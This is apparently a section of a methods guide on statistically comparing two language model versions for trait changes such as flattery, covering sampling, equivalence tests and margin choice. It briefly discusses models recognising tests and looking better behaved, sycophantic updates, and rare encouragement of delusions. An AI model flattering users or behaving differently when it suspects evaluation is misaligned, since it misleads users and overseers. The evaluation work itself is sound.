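The evaluator starts by naming the traits and the population of uses, for example "flattery in English conversations with a general assistant". The next step is to divide that population into strata, or kinds of use, and draw prompts at random from each. Drawing equal numbers makes sure that the less common kinds aren't missed, but the overall average then has to weight each kind by its share of real use. Suppose that 50 prompts from each of four kinds give these results:

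| Kind of use | Share of conversations | Rise in flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and instructions | 60% | 0.0 |
| Feedback on writing | 25% | 0.4 |
| Personal advice | 10% | 0.3 |
| Opinions and debate | 5% | 0.1 |

The simple average is 0.20, but the average user's conversations became more flattering by only about 0.14. The standard error of the weighted average is

√(Σ W²s²/n)

where W is a stratum's share of use, s is the standard deviation of the gaps within it, and n is its number of prompts. If s is 0.7 everywhere, this gives 0.065, compared with 0.049 for the simple average. The weighted figure is less precise because it depends mostly on the 50 prompts about facts and instructions. An evaluator who cares mainly about the overall figure should draw more of those. How many prompts the whole set needs depends on the variance components.

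The reference set also needs some prompts with several paraphrases, which the evaluator should choose before seeing any answers. Lin suggests varying the framing of the question, the labels and order of any options, and the punctuation. Someone has to check that each paraphrase keeps the original meaning. For estimating the average gap between versions, 15 different prompts are better than 5 prompts in three wordings each, because every new prompt also adds a new wording. Paraphrases are needed to test whether a change on a particular prompt still appears when the prompt is reworded, so it may be enough to paraphrase a random third of the set.

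Some traits show only over several turns. A model may correct a user's mistake once and then give in when the user insists. The simplest way to test this is to have both versions reply to a fixed transcript that ends with a user's message. But if version A wrote the earlier replies, version B may copy A's manner, and the two will look more alike than they are. Transcripts from a third model avoid favouring either version. The evaluator could instead fix only the user's messages and let each version write its own replies, but a scripted message may then not fit what the model has just said.

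In early experiments, Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement in their predictions of misbehaviour rates when they simulated several turns, but they weren't predicting changes in tone. Long cases still belong in the set if people use the model for long tasks, because OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in such tasks.

A pilot can identify prompts that have little room to show a change. If the old version already gets the top rating for flattery on a prompt, a more flattering version can't score higher. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) treats the same problem in tests of ability. It uses item response theory, in which the information that a question gives about a model's ability is

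a² × p × (1 − p)

where p is the model's chance of a right answer and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A question that a model gets right 95% of the time gives about a fifth as much information as an equally sharp one that it gets right half the time.

The evaluator should use only the old version's pilot runs to decide which prompts to drop, and then collect new runs for the comparison. Anyone who has seen the new version's answers may unintentionally keep the prompts that show a change. But this rule doesn't remove all bias. A new habit of flattery is most likely to be noticeable on prompts where the old version never flattered, so dropping all of those would hide it. It would also leave the prompts on which the old version was unusually flattering, so the new version would tend to look better. It is safer to keep a random tenth of the prompts on which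 the old version never flattered and count each ten times in the average.

### Which system message?

Leaving out the system message is the simplest choice, and it removes one possible difference between the versions. The result then applies to people who call the model directly without their own instructions, but it may not apply to the company's chat product, which has a default system message.

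Using the default answers the question that most users of the product care about. The difficulty is that a provider may change the message and the weights at the same time. An evaluator who knows both messages can run each version under each of them. Suppose that the average flattery ratings are:

| | Old message | New message |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Version B | 3.0 | 3.3 |

Users saw flattery rise from 2.8 to 3.3. The new weights added 0.2 points under the old message and 0.3 under the new one, so the weights and the message each caused part of the rise.

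To draw conclusions about the applications that other companies build on a model, the evaluator needs a sample of system messages. Pasquini and colleagues collected 60, some from the internet and some generated by a program, because they didn't know which message an application would use. The sample should resemble the messages that developers write. If half of them give the model an unusual persona, the measured variation between messages will be far too large for ordinary applications. It is sensible to give every prompt to both versions without a system message, then repeat the test with either the default system message or the sample, depending on whose experience matters.

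### Keeping the set usable as it ages

Public prompts can end up in the training data of later models. This is a particular problem when comparing versions, because the newer one is usually more likely to have been trained on them. Lin warns that a model may retrieve a familiar answer instead of showing a tendency of its own, and recommends parallel forms, which ask for the same thing in clearly different words. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), which systematically reworded benchmark questions, concludes that benchmarks rank models reasonably well but overestimate their ability. This supports using benchmarks for comparisons only if all the models benefit about equally from the original wording.

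An evaluator can check this by giving both versions the public prompts and a new parallel form of each. If flattery falls by 0.5 points between versions on the public prompts but by 0.1 on the new forms, then 0.4 points of the fall depend on the familiar wording. The evaluator needs to test both versions because the new forms may invite less flattery from both.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested, which OpenAI says has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests. A new version that is better at spotting tests may look better behaved without having changed in ordinary use. Using real conversations helps, because Williams and colleagues found that models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often in their simulations as in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests. Where the evaluator can read a model's reasoning, it helps to count how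 often each version mentions being tested and report that alongside the trait scores.

Even a secret set goes out of date. The WildChat conversations are two to three years older than the use they were supposed to predict, and the Chatbot Arena prompts that Findeis and colleagues used come from the summer of 2024. Models may now answer questions about that year's news or software with corrections and caveats unrelated to their character.

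A private holdout, a part of the set that the evaluator never publishes, guards against contamination. Others can still check the work if the evaluator publishes the sampling rules, some example prompts from the same strata, and a checksum (a short code that would change if anyone altered the file). A provider that receives the prompts can see the holdout, so the evaluator should also find out whether that provider stores requests or trains on them. If the gap between versions is clearly different on the public part than on the holdout, the public part may be contaminated.

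To keep the topics current, the evaluator can replace perhaps a quarter of the prompts each year. Exam boards, which write a new paper every year, handle a similar problem with test equating. They include some of the same questions in two papers, and from the results on those they can tell whether the new paper is harder or the new candidates are weaker. The shared questions should cover the same subjects as the whole paper, so the evaluator should retire prompts from every stratum, not just the most dated one.

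The best way to link two sets of prompts is to run the older versions on the new prompts too. If the provider has withdrawn version A, another version, B, can link the sets if it has answered both. Suppose B averages 3.0 for flattery on the old set and 2.8 on the new one, a drop of 0.2 points. If version C averages 3.1 on the new set, that corresponds to 3.3 on the old one. A averaged 2.9 on the old set, so C is more flattering than A by 0.4 points, rather than the 0.2 found by subtracting A's old-set score from C's new-set score.

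This calculation assumes that changing the prompts affects C as much as B, but a version-by-prompt interaction could make that false. Comparing A and C directly on the prompts that both sets share provides a check. If C is only 0.1 points more flattering than A on those prompts, the link is doubtful.

When candidates do far better on one shared exam question than on the rest, examiners suspect a leak and may discard the question. An evaluator should be slower to discard a prompt, because a real change in the model can produce the same pattern. One test for a leak is to give the model the first half of the prompt and see whether it completes the rest word for word. Comparing two versions through the releases between them adds error at each step, so versions several releases apart are best compared directly on the prompts both have answered, as long as enough of those remain.

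## When may two versions be declared alike?

Before a company switches its product from version A to version B, it may want to know that B is no more flattering. An ordinary significance test can't establish that. Suppose B scores 0.05 points higher than A, with a standard error of 0.130, as in the earlier design with 20 prompts and 5 system messages. The 95% interval runs from −0.20 to 0.30, so the difference is not significant. But a true rise of 0.10 points would fit this result just as well as no rise, and a rise of 0.25 is also compatible with it.

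Treating a non-significant result as proof of likeness also rewards careless work, because fewer runs and noisier scores make a significant difference harder to find. The mistake is common. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained the words "no effect". In almost all of them, the researchers based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

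Drug companies have a similar problem when they want to show that a copy of a medicine reaches the blood in the same amount as the original. For years, they commonly declared the two equivalent if the difference between them was not significant and the study had an estimated 80% chance of detecting a difference big enough to matter. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) shows that this rule is illogical. Suppose that differences under 20 units don't matter and a study finds a difference of 10. The rule declares the drugs equivalent if the standard error is 6 but not if it is 2, even though the smaller error makes it much more certain that the true difference is below 20.

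### Two one-sided tests

In Schuirmann's alternative method, the null hypothesis is that the two versions differ by at least the equivalence margin m, and the evaluator has to reject it. Let d be the observed difference and SE its standard error.

1. Fix m before seeing any data.
2. Test whether the true difference could be −m or lower, by computing (d + m)/SE.
3. Test whether it could be +m or higher, by computing (m − d)/SE.
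4. Declare the versions alike only if both results are above 1.645, the value that a bell curve exceeds 5% of the time. (Small samples need a somewhat higher value.)

With a margin of 0.20 and an observed difference of 0.05, the earlier 20 × 5 and 40 × 20 designs give:

| Standard error | (d + m)/SE | (m − d)/SE | 90% interval | Alike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.130 | 1.92 | 1.15 | −0.16 to 0.26 | Not shown |
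| 0.068 | 3.68 | 2.21 | −0.06 to 0.16 | Yes |

You can get the same answer faster by checking whether the whole 90% interval lies between −m and +m. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error on its own side. You don't need to correct for running two tests, and *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives a short proof. If B is really at least 0.20 points more flattering than A, it will pass the test against +0.20 at most 5% of the time. Requiring it to pass the other test as well cannot raise the chance of wrongly declaring the versions alike.

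The 20 × 5 design has a standard error of 0.130, so it could never show that two versions are alike at this margin. Its 90% interval extends 0.21 points on either side of the estimate and would cross the margin even if the observed difference were zero. The 40 × 20 design would have an 80% chance of showing that the versions are alike if the true gap were zero, 69% if it were 0.05, and 43% if it were 0.10.

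Leaving out a source of variation can produce false claims of likeness as easily as false claims of change. With the earlier design of 100 runs on a single prompt, an evaluator who counted only the noise between runs would get an interval from −0.07 to 0.17 and declare the versions alike. With all sources counted, the interval is −0.53 to 0.63. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) finds a set-up using GPT-5.3 Chat equivalent to GPT-5.2 within 5 points on 635 rules, but each model answered only once, at temperature zero, and the researchers acknowledge that their intervals leave out sampling noise and sensitivity to paraphrase.

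### Four possible results

An evaluator can run an ordinary test for a difference alongside the test for likeness. Together they have four possible results, shown here for a margin of 0.20:

| Observed difference | Standard error | 90% interval | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.068 | −0.06 to 0.16 | −0.08 to 0.18 | Alike within the margin |
| 0.08 | 0.030 | 0.03 to 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.14 | Different, but too little to matter |
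| 0.20 | 0.068 | 0.09 to 0.31 | 0.07 to 0.33 | Different, perhaps enough to matter |
| 0.05 | 0.130 | −0.16 to 0.26 | −0.20 to 0.30 | Undecided |

The second row means that the evaluator measured a small change precisely, so it isn't contradictory. For example, in *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four of the 12 models tested for equivalence did significantly better in one language than in the other, but by at most 4.8 points, within the 10-point margin.

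In the third row, B is more flattering, but we can't tell whether the change is large enough to matter. To show that it is, the whole interval would have to lie above 0.20. Lakens's textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* calls checking for this a minimum effect test. The last row is the one that people most often misreport as "no change". More data would probably turn it into one of the other three.

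### How small is too small to matter?

The choice of margin can decide the result. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) tested whether eight models reproduced a pattern in people's support for affordable housing. With the margin fixed beforehand at 0.20 points, only Qwen 2.5 passed. No model would have passed with a margin of 0.10, and Phi-4 would also have passed with 0.25. Schuirmann wanted medical experts, not statisticians, to set the margin. For a model's character, people who know how a change would affect users should set it.

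One approach is to find the smallest difference that people notice. Anvari and Lakens (2021), in *Using Anchor-Based Methods to Determine the Smallest Effect Size of Interest*, had people fill in a questionnaire about their mood twice and asked them the second time whether they felt any different. The average change in score among those who felt "a little" more or less positive is the smallest difference people experience. For flattery, an evaluator could show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and average the difference in ratings over the pairs where they found one answer a little more flattering.

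This is a good standard when an effect depends on somebody noticing it. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* describes a study that tested the theory that women's faces redden during the fertile phase of their cycle as a signal to men. Their faces did redden, but too little for men to see, which refuted the theory. Flattery is different because it may influence people who don't notice it. A rise in flattery too small for any single user to detect might also matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

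Another way to set the margin is to find the smallest change that would alter a decision. Suppose upgrading to a new version would save a company $10,000 a month. The company handles 100,000 conversations a month, and each one the model refuses costs $5 in staff time. A rise of 2 percentage points in refusals would use up the saving, so the margin is 2 points. A fall in refusals would do no harm here, so the company needs only the test against +2, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test.

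A third approach to setting the margin starts from two versions that everyone agrees are different, such as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 and the version before it. If their flattery ratings differed by 0.8 points, the margin should be well below that, perhaps a quarter of it. Such a pair can also show when a margin is too wide. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared the prediction error of five similar language model designs. Half of the ten pairs were equivalent at a margin of 0.02, and all ten were at 0.03 and 0.05. A different type of design, included as a control, differed from the best of the five by 0.033, with a 90% interval from 0.025 to 0.041. The control was correctly not counted as equivalent at a margin of 0.03, but it would have been at 0.05.

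When none of these is possible, researchers often use a fraction of a standard deviation as the margin. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) had people rate sound quality from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of about 0.88. A common rule of thumb, half a standard deviation, would have given a margin of 0.44. The researchers chose 0.25, and their small model passed against GPT-4o mini with a 90% interval from 0.002 to 0.229, but it would have failed with a margin of 0.20. The rule of thumb isn't based on what matters to a listener, and it allows a larger difference when the ratings are more scattered. If an evaluator uses it, it is better to convert the margin into points from earlier data before the main test.

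Lakens suggests a further fallback: setting the margin at the smallest effect that the available sample can reliably test. With 100 people in each group, that is about 0.41 standard deviations. He acknowledges that a small study can then rule out only large effects. A small sample is a weak reason to use this fallback when testing language models, since extra runs usually cost much less than extra people.

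### Noise as a margin

A same-version baseline, which measures how much one version's results differ between runs, is needed to show that a change is real, but it is a poor guide to whether the change matters. If two versions are declared alike whenever they differ by no more than some multiple of that noise, a noisier model is allowed to change more, and so is any model whose judge scores erratically.

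In *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of visual counting, the standard deviation between repeats of the whole test ranged from 0.19 points for GPT-6 Astra in one condition to 2.47 for Kimi K3 in another. The researchers treat two single runs as distinguishable if they differ by more than 1.96 × √2 standard deviations. If this threshold were used as an equivalence margin, two versions could be declared alike despite a change of 0.5 points for GPT-6 Astra or 6.8 for Kimi K3. Much of the range in standard deviations is probably due to chance, because each comes from only three repeats. Even if all 18 combinations of model and condition were equally noisy, the largest estimate would typically be about nine times the smallest. The margin would therefore be partly random, as well as too wide for noisy models.

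Very low noise can make even a small difference look large when it is measured in standard deviations. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports differences of more than 30 standard deviations because its repeated runs hardly varied. The researchers warn against reading these as conventional effect sizes.

The case for basing the margin on variation among people is stronger. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) sets its margin at a fraction of the natural variability among human annotators, on the grounds that people already tolerate differences of that size. This margin doesn't depend on how noisy the model is, although careless annotators could widen it.

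Variation between prompts is still worth reporting alongside the test. Suppose that B is 0.10 points more flattering than A, while rewording a request typically moves either version's rating by 0.30. A user can then see that wording affects flattery about three times as much as the choice of version. But this ratio shouldn't decide whether the versions are alike, because rewording raises flattery for some users and lowers it for others, whereas the new version may raise it for nearly everyone. The same rise would also look smaller relative to the effect of wording if B were more sensitive to wording than A. The evaluator should therefore report both numbers and their ratio, but test the change against a margin in points.

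### A margin of five points

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different companies' products were equivalent. The paper uses "drift" to mean how far a model's answer departs from an expert's reference answer, not a change over time. Forty-seven people each put 62 questions to ten products and rated every answer from 1 to 5 for how faithfully it matched the reference. Eight of the products, including ChatGPT, Llama and Grok, had average deviations between 77.6% and 80.5%. All 28 pairs among these eight were equivalent with a margin of 5 percentage points (0.2 points on the rating scale), and 24 were equivalent with a margin of 3 percentage points.

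The researchers name an unpaired test, which ignores the fact that every product answered the same questions. By their published figures, only about 9 of the 28 pairs would pass that test at 3 points. About 24 would pass a paired test, so the researchers probably compared the products question by question, which is the better method.

Their 5-point margin is harder to defend. They justify it by comparison with the gap of 30 to 48 points between the eight products and the two most faithful ones, Claude and Gemini. On questions of professional knowledge, that gap was only 19 points. The gap is also a result of the same study, so it can't have been their reason for the margin if they chose it in advance. The eight products had average ratings of 1.8 to 1.9 on a scale that starts at 1, which left little room for them to differ. Two answers can also be equally far from the reference and very unlike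 each other. The result is good evidence that the eight products scored about equally on this measure, but weak evidence that they behave alike.

### How many questions a claim of likeness needs

Companies often say that a compressed model, whose weights they have stored with fewer digits, is as good as the original. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 such claims and found that none stated a margin in advance. Ten gave no number, only words like "negligible".

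Singh also collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original, each on one test, and applied a margin of 2 percentage points. The counts imply this split:

| Result | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Alike within 2 points | 110 |
| Significantly different, but within 2 points | 11 |
| Significantly different, not shown to be within 2 points | 379 |
| Undecided | 1,207 |

Most of the comparisons were therefore too small to support a claim either way. The median difference in accuracy was 2.2 points, while the median share of questions that switched between right and wrong was 12%. In 145 comparisons the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

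These switches determine how many questions a paired test needs. If p is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right, Singh's formula is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × p / m²

with m as a proportion, so that 2 points is 0.02. The difficulty of the questions doesn't come into it. GPQA is harder than MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, but at 2 points it needs only 749 questions compared with MMLU's 2,164, because compression changed fewer of its answers.

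Singh intends these numbers to give an 80% chance of showing likeness when the true difference is zero, but the real chance is 60%. The formula allows for an estimate that is too high by chance but not for one that is too low, and either can make the versions fail. Lakens's formula allows for both, which means replacing 0.842 with 1.282 and using about 1.4 times as many questions. For MMLU, where p is typically 0.14, the numbers are:

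| Margin | Singh's figure | For a real 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| ±1 point | 8,656 | 12,000 |
| ±2 points | 2,164 | 3,000 |
| ±3 points | 962 | 1,330 |

Successive versions of a model may disagree more often than a model and its compressed copy. If exactly one of two versions is right on a fifth of the questions, declaring them alike within a margin of 2 points requires about 4,300 questions. The number rises if the true difference is above zero, and no sample is large enough if the true difference equals the margin.

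Singh recommends that anyone claiming two models are alike declare a margin, run the paired test, report the share of changed answers alongside the change in accuracy, state how many questions the claim needed, and publish the result for each question. These recommendations also apply to new model versions. For character ratings, the variance of the differences between paired ratings replaces p.

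### Margins found afterwards

An evaluator who picks the margin after seeing the interval can always pick one wide enough for the result to pass. The undecided result above, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.26, would pass at a margin of 0.27.

In their study of judges, Zhang and Yang gave the old and new versions of a judge the same background facts to see whether their scores would move closer together. The gap narrowed by only 0.06 standard deviations, and the data rule out an effect of 0.143 or more. Because the 0.143 figure came from the data, they call it an exclusion bound, not a finding of equivalence. Another experiment had a bound of 0.427, which they consider too wide to be evidence of no effect. They even list a bound for a contrast whose 95% interval, 0.06 to 0.37, excludes zero.

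An exclusion bound is still worth publishing because readers can compare it with their own margins. Someone who had decided beforehand that only changes above 0.30 matter could accept the undecided flattery result as evidence that the two versions are alike. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models' internal states, similarly uses a margin of 7 points that a reviewer had suggested. The researchers applied it only after seeing their main results, so they label the test exploratory.

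### The Bayesian version

Kruschke's region of practical equivalence is the Bayesian counterpart of the margin. The evaluator starts with a prior, a distribution describing which differences are plausible, and updates it with the data. If the interval containing the most probable values lies entirely inside the region, the versions count as alike. With a flat prior and an interval of the same width, this method gives the same verdict as two one-sided tests.

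The calculation also gives a probability, which is easier to interpret than a yes-or-no answer. With a flat prior and an observed difference of 0.05 points, the chance that the true difference is within 0.20 points of zero is 85% when the standard error is 0.130 and 99% when it is 0.068.

A more informative prior can change the verdict. Suppose past changes in flattery, up or down, had a standard deviation of 0.10 points. Combining this prior with the undecided result gives a 90% interval from −0.11 to 0.15, so the versions can be declared alike. Using this prior is reasonable if the new update resembles the old ones. But people run such tests to catch updates that don't, so the evaluator should also report the result with a flat prior.

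### Many traits and rare changes

Two versions have the same character only if the difference on every trait that matters is within the margin set for that trait. Averaging the traits can hide a large change in one of them. If nine traits stay the same and flattery rises by 0.8 points, the average of all ten rises by only 0.08.

Requiring every trait to pass doesn't raise the risk of a false claim above 5%, for the same reason that running two one-sided tests doesn't. But it makes it harder to show that two versions are alike when they really are. If each of ten independent traits has an 80% chance of passing, the chance that all ten pass is 11%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 1.8 times as many runs. An evaluator who instead wants to name whichever traits pass needs stricter tests, because each trait is then a separate chance to make a false claim. *PRISM* uses 98% intervals instead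 of 90% intervals for its five claims.

An average over prompts can also hide changes, as it did with the Gemma judges that Zhang and Yang compared. In the worked example, the gap between versions varies across combinations of prompt and system message with a standard deviation of 0.35 points. If the average gap is 0.05 points, the versions differ by more than 0.20 points in 57% of combinations, even though they are alike on average. An evaluator who wants to claim that two versions are alike for each kind of use has to test each kind separately.

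The most serious problem is that an average can hide rare behaviour. Suppose the new version starts to encourage a user's delusions in 1% of conversations, and the flattery rating of those answers rises from 1 to 5. The average rises by only 0.04 points, far inside the margin. The evaluator needs to separately measure the share of conversations in which such behaviour occurs, set a margin for that share, and test only for an increase.

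Ruling out a small difference in a rare behaviour takes many conversations. If the new version never shows the behaviour in 3,000 independent conversations, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. If the old version already shows it in 0.1% of conversations, the evaluator needs roughly 12,000 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling. Prompts written to provoke the behaviour would require fewer conversations, but the results can't show that the versions are alike in ordinary use.
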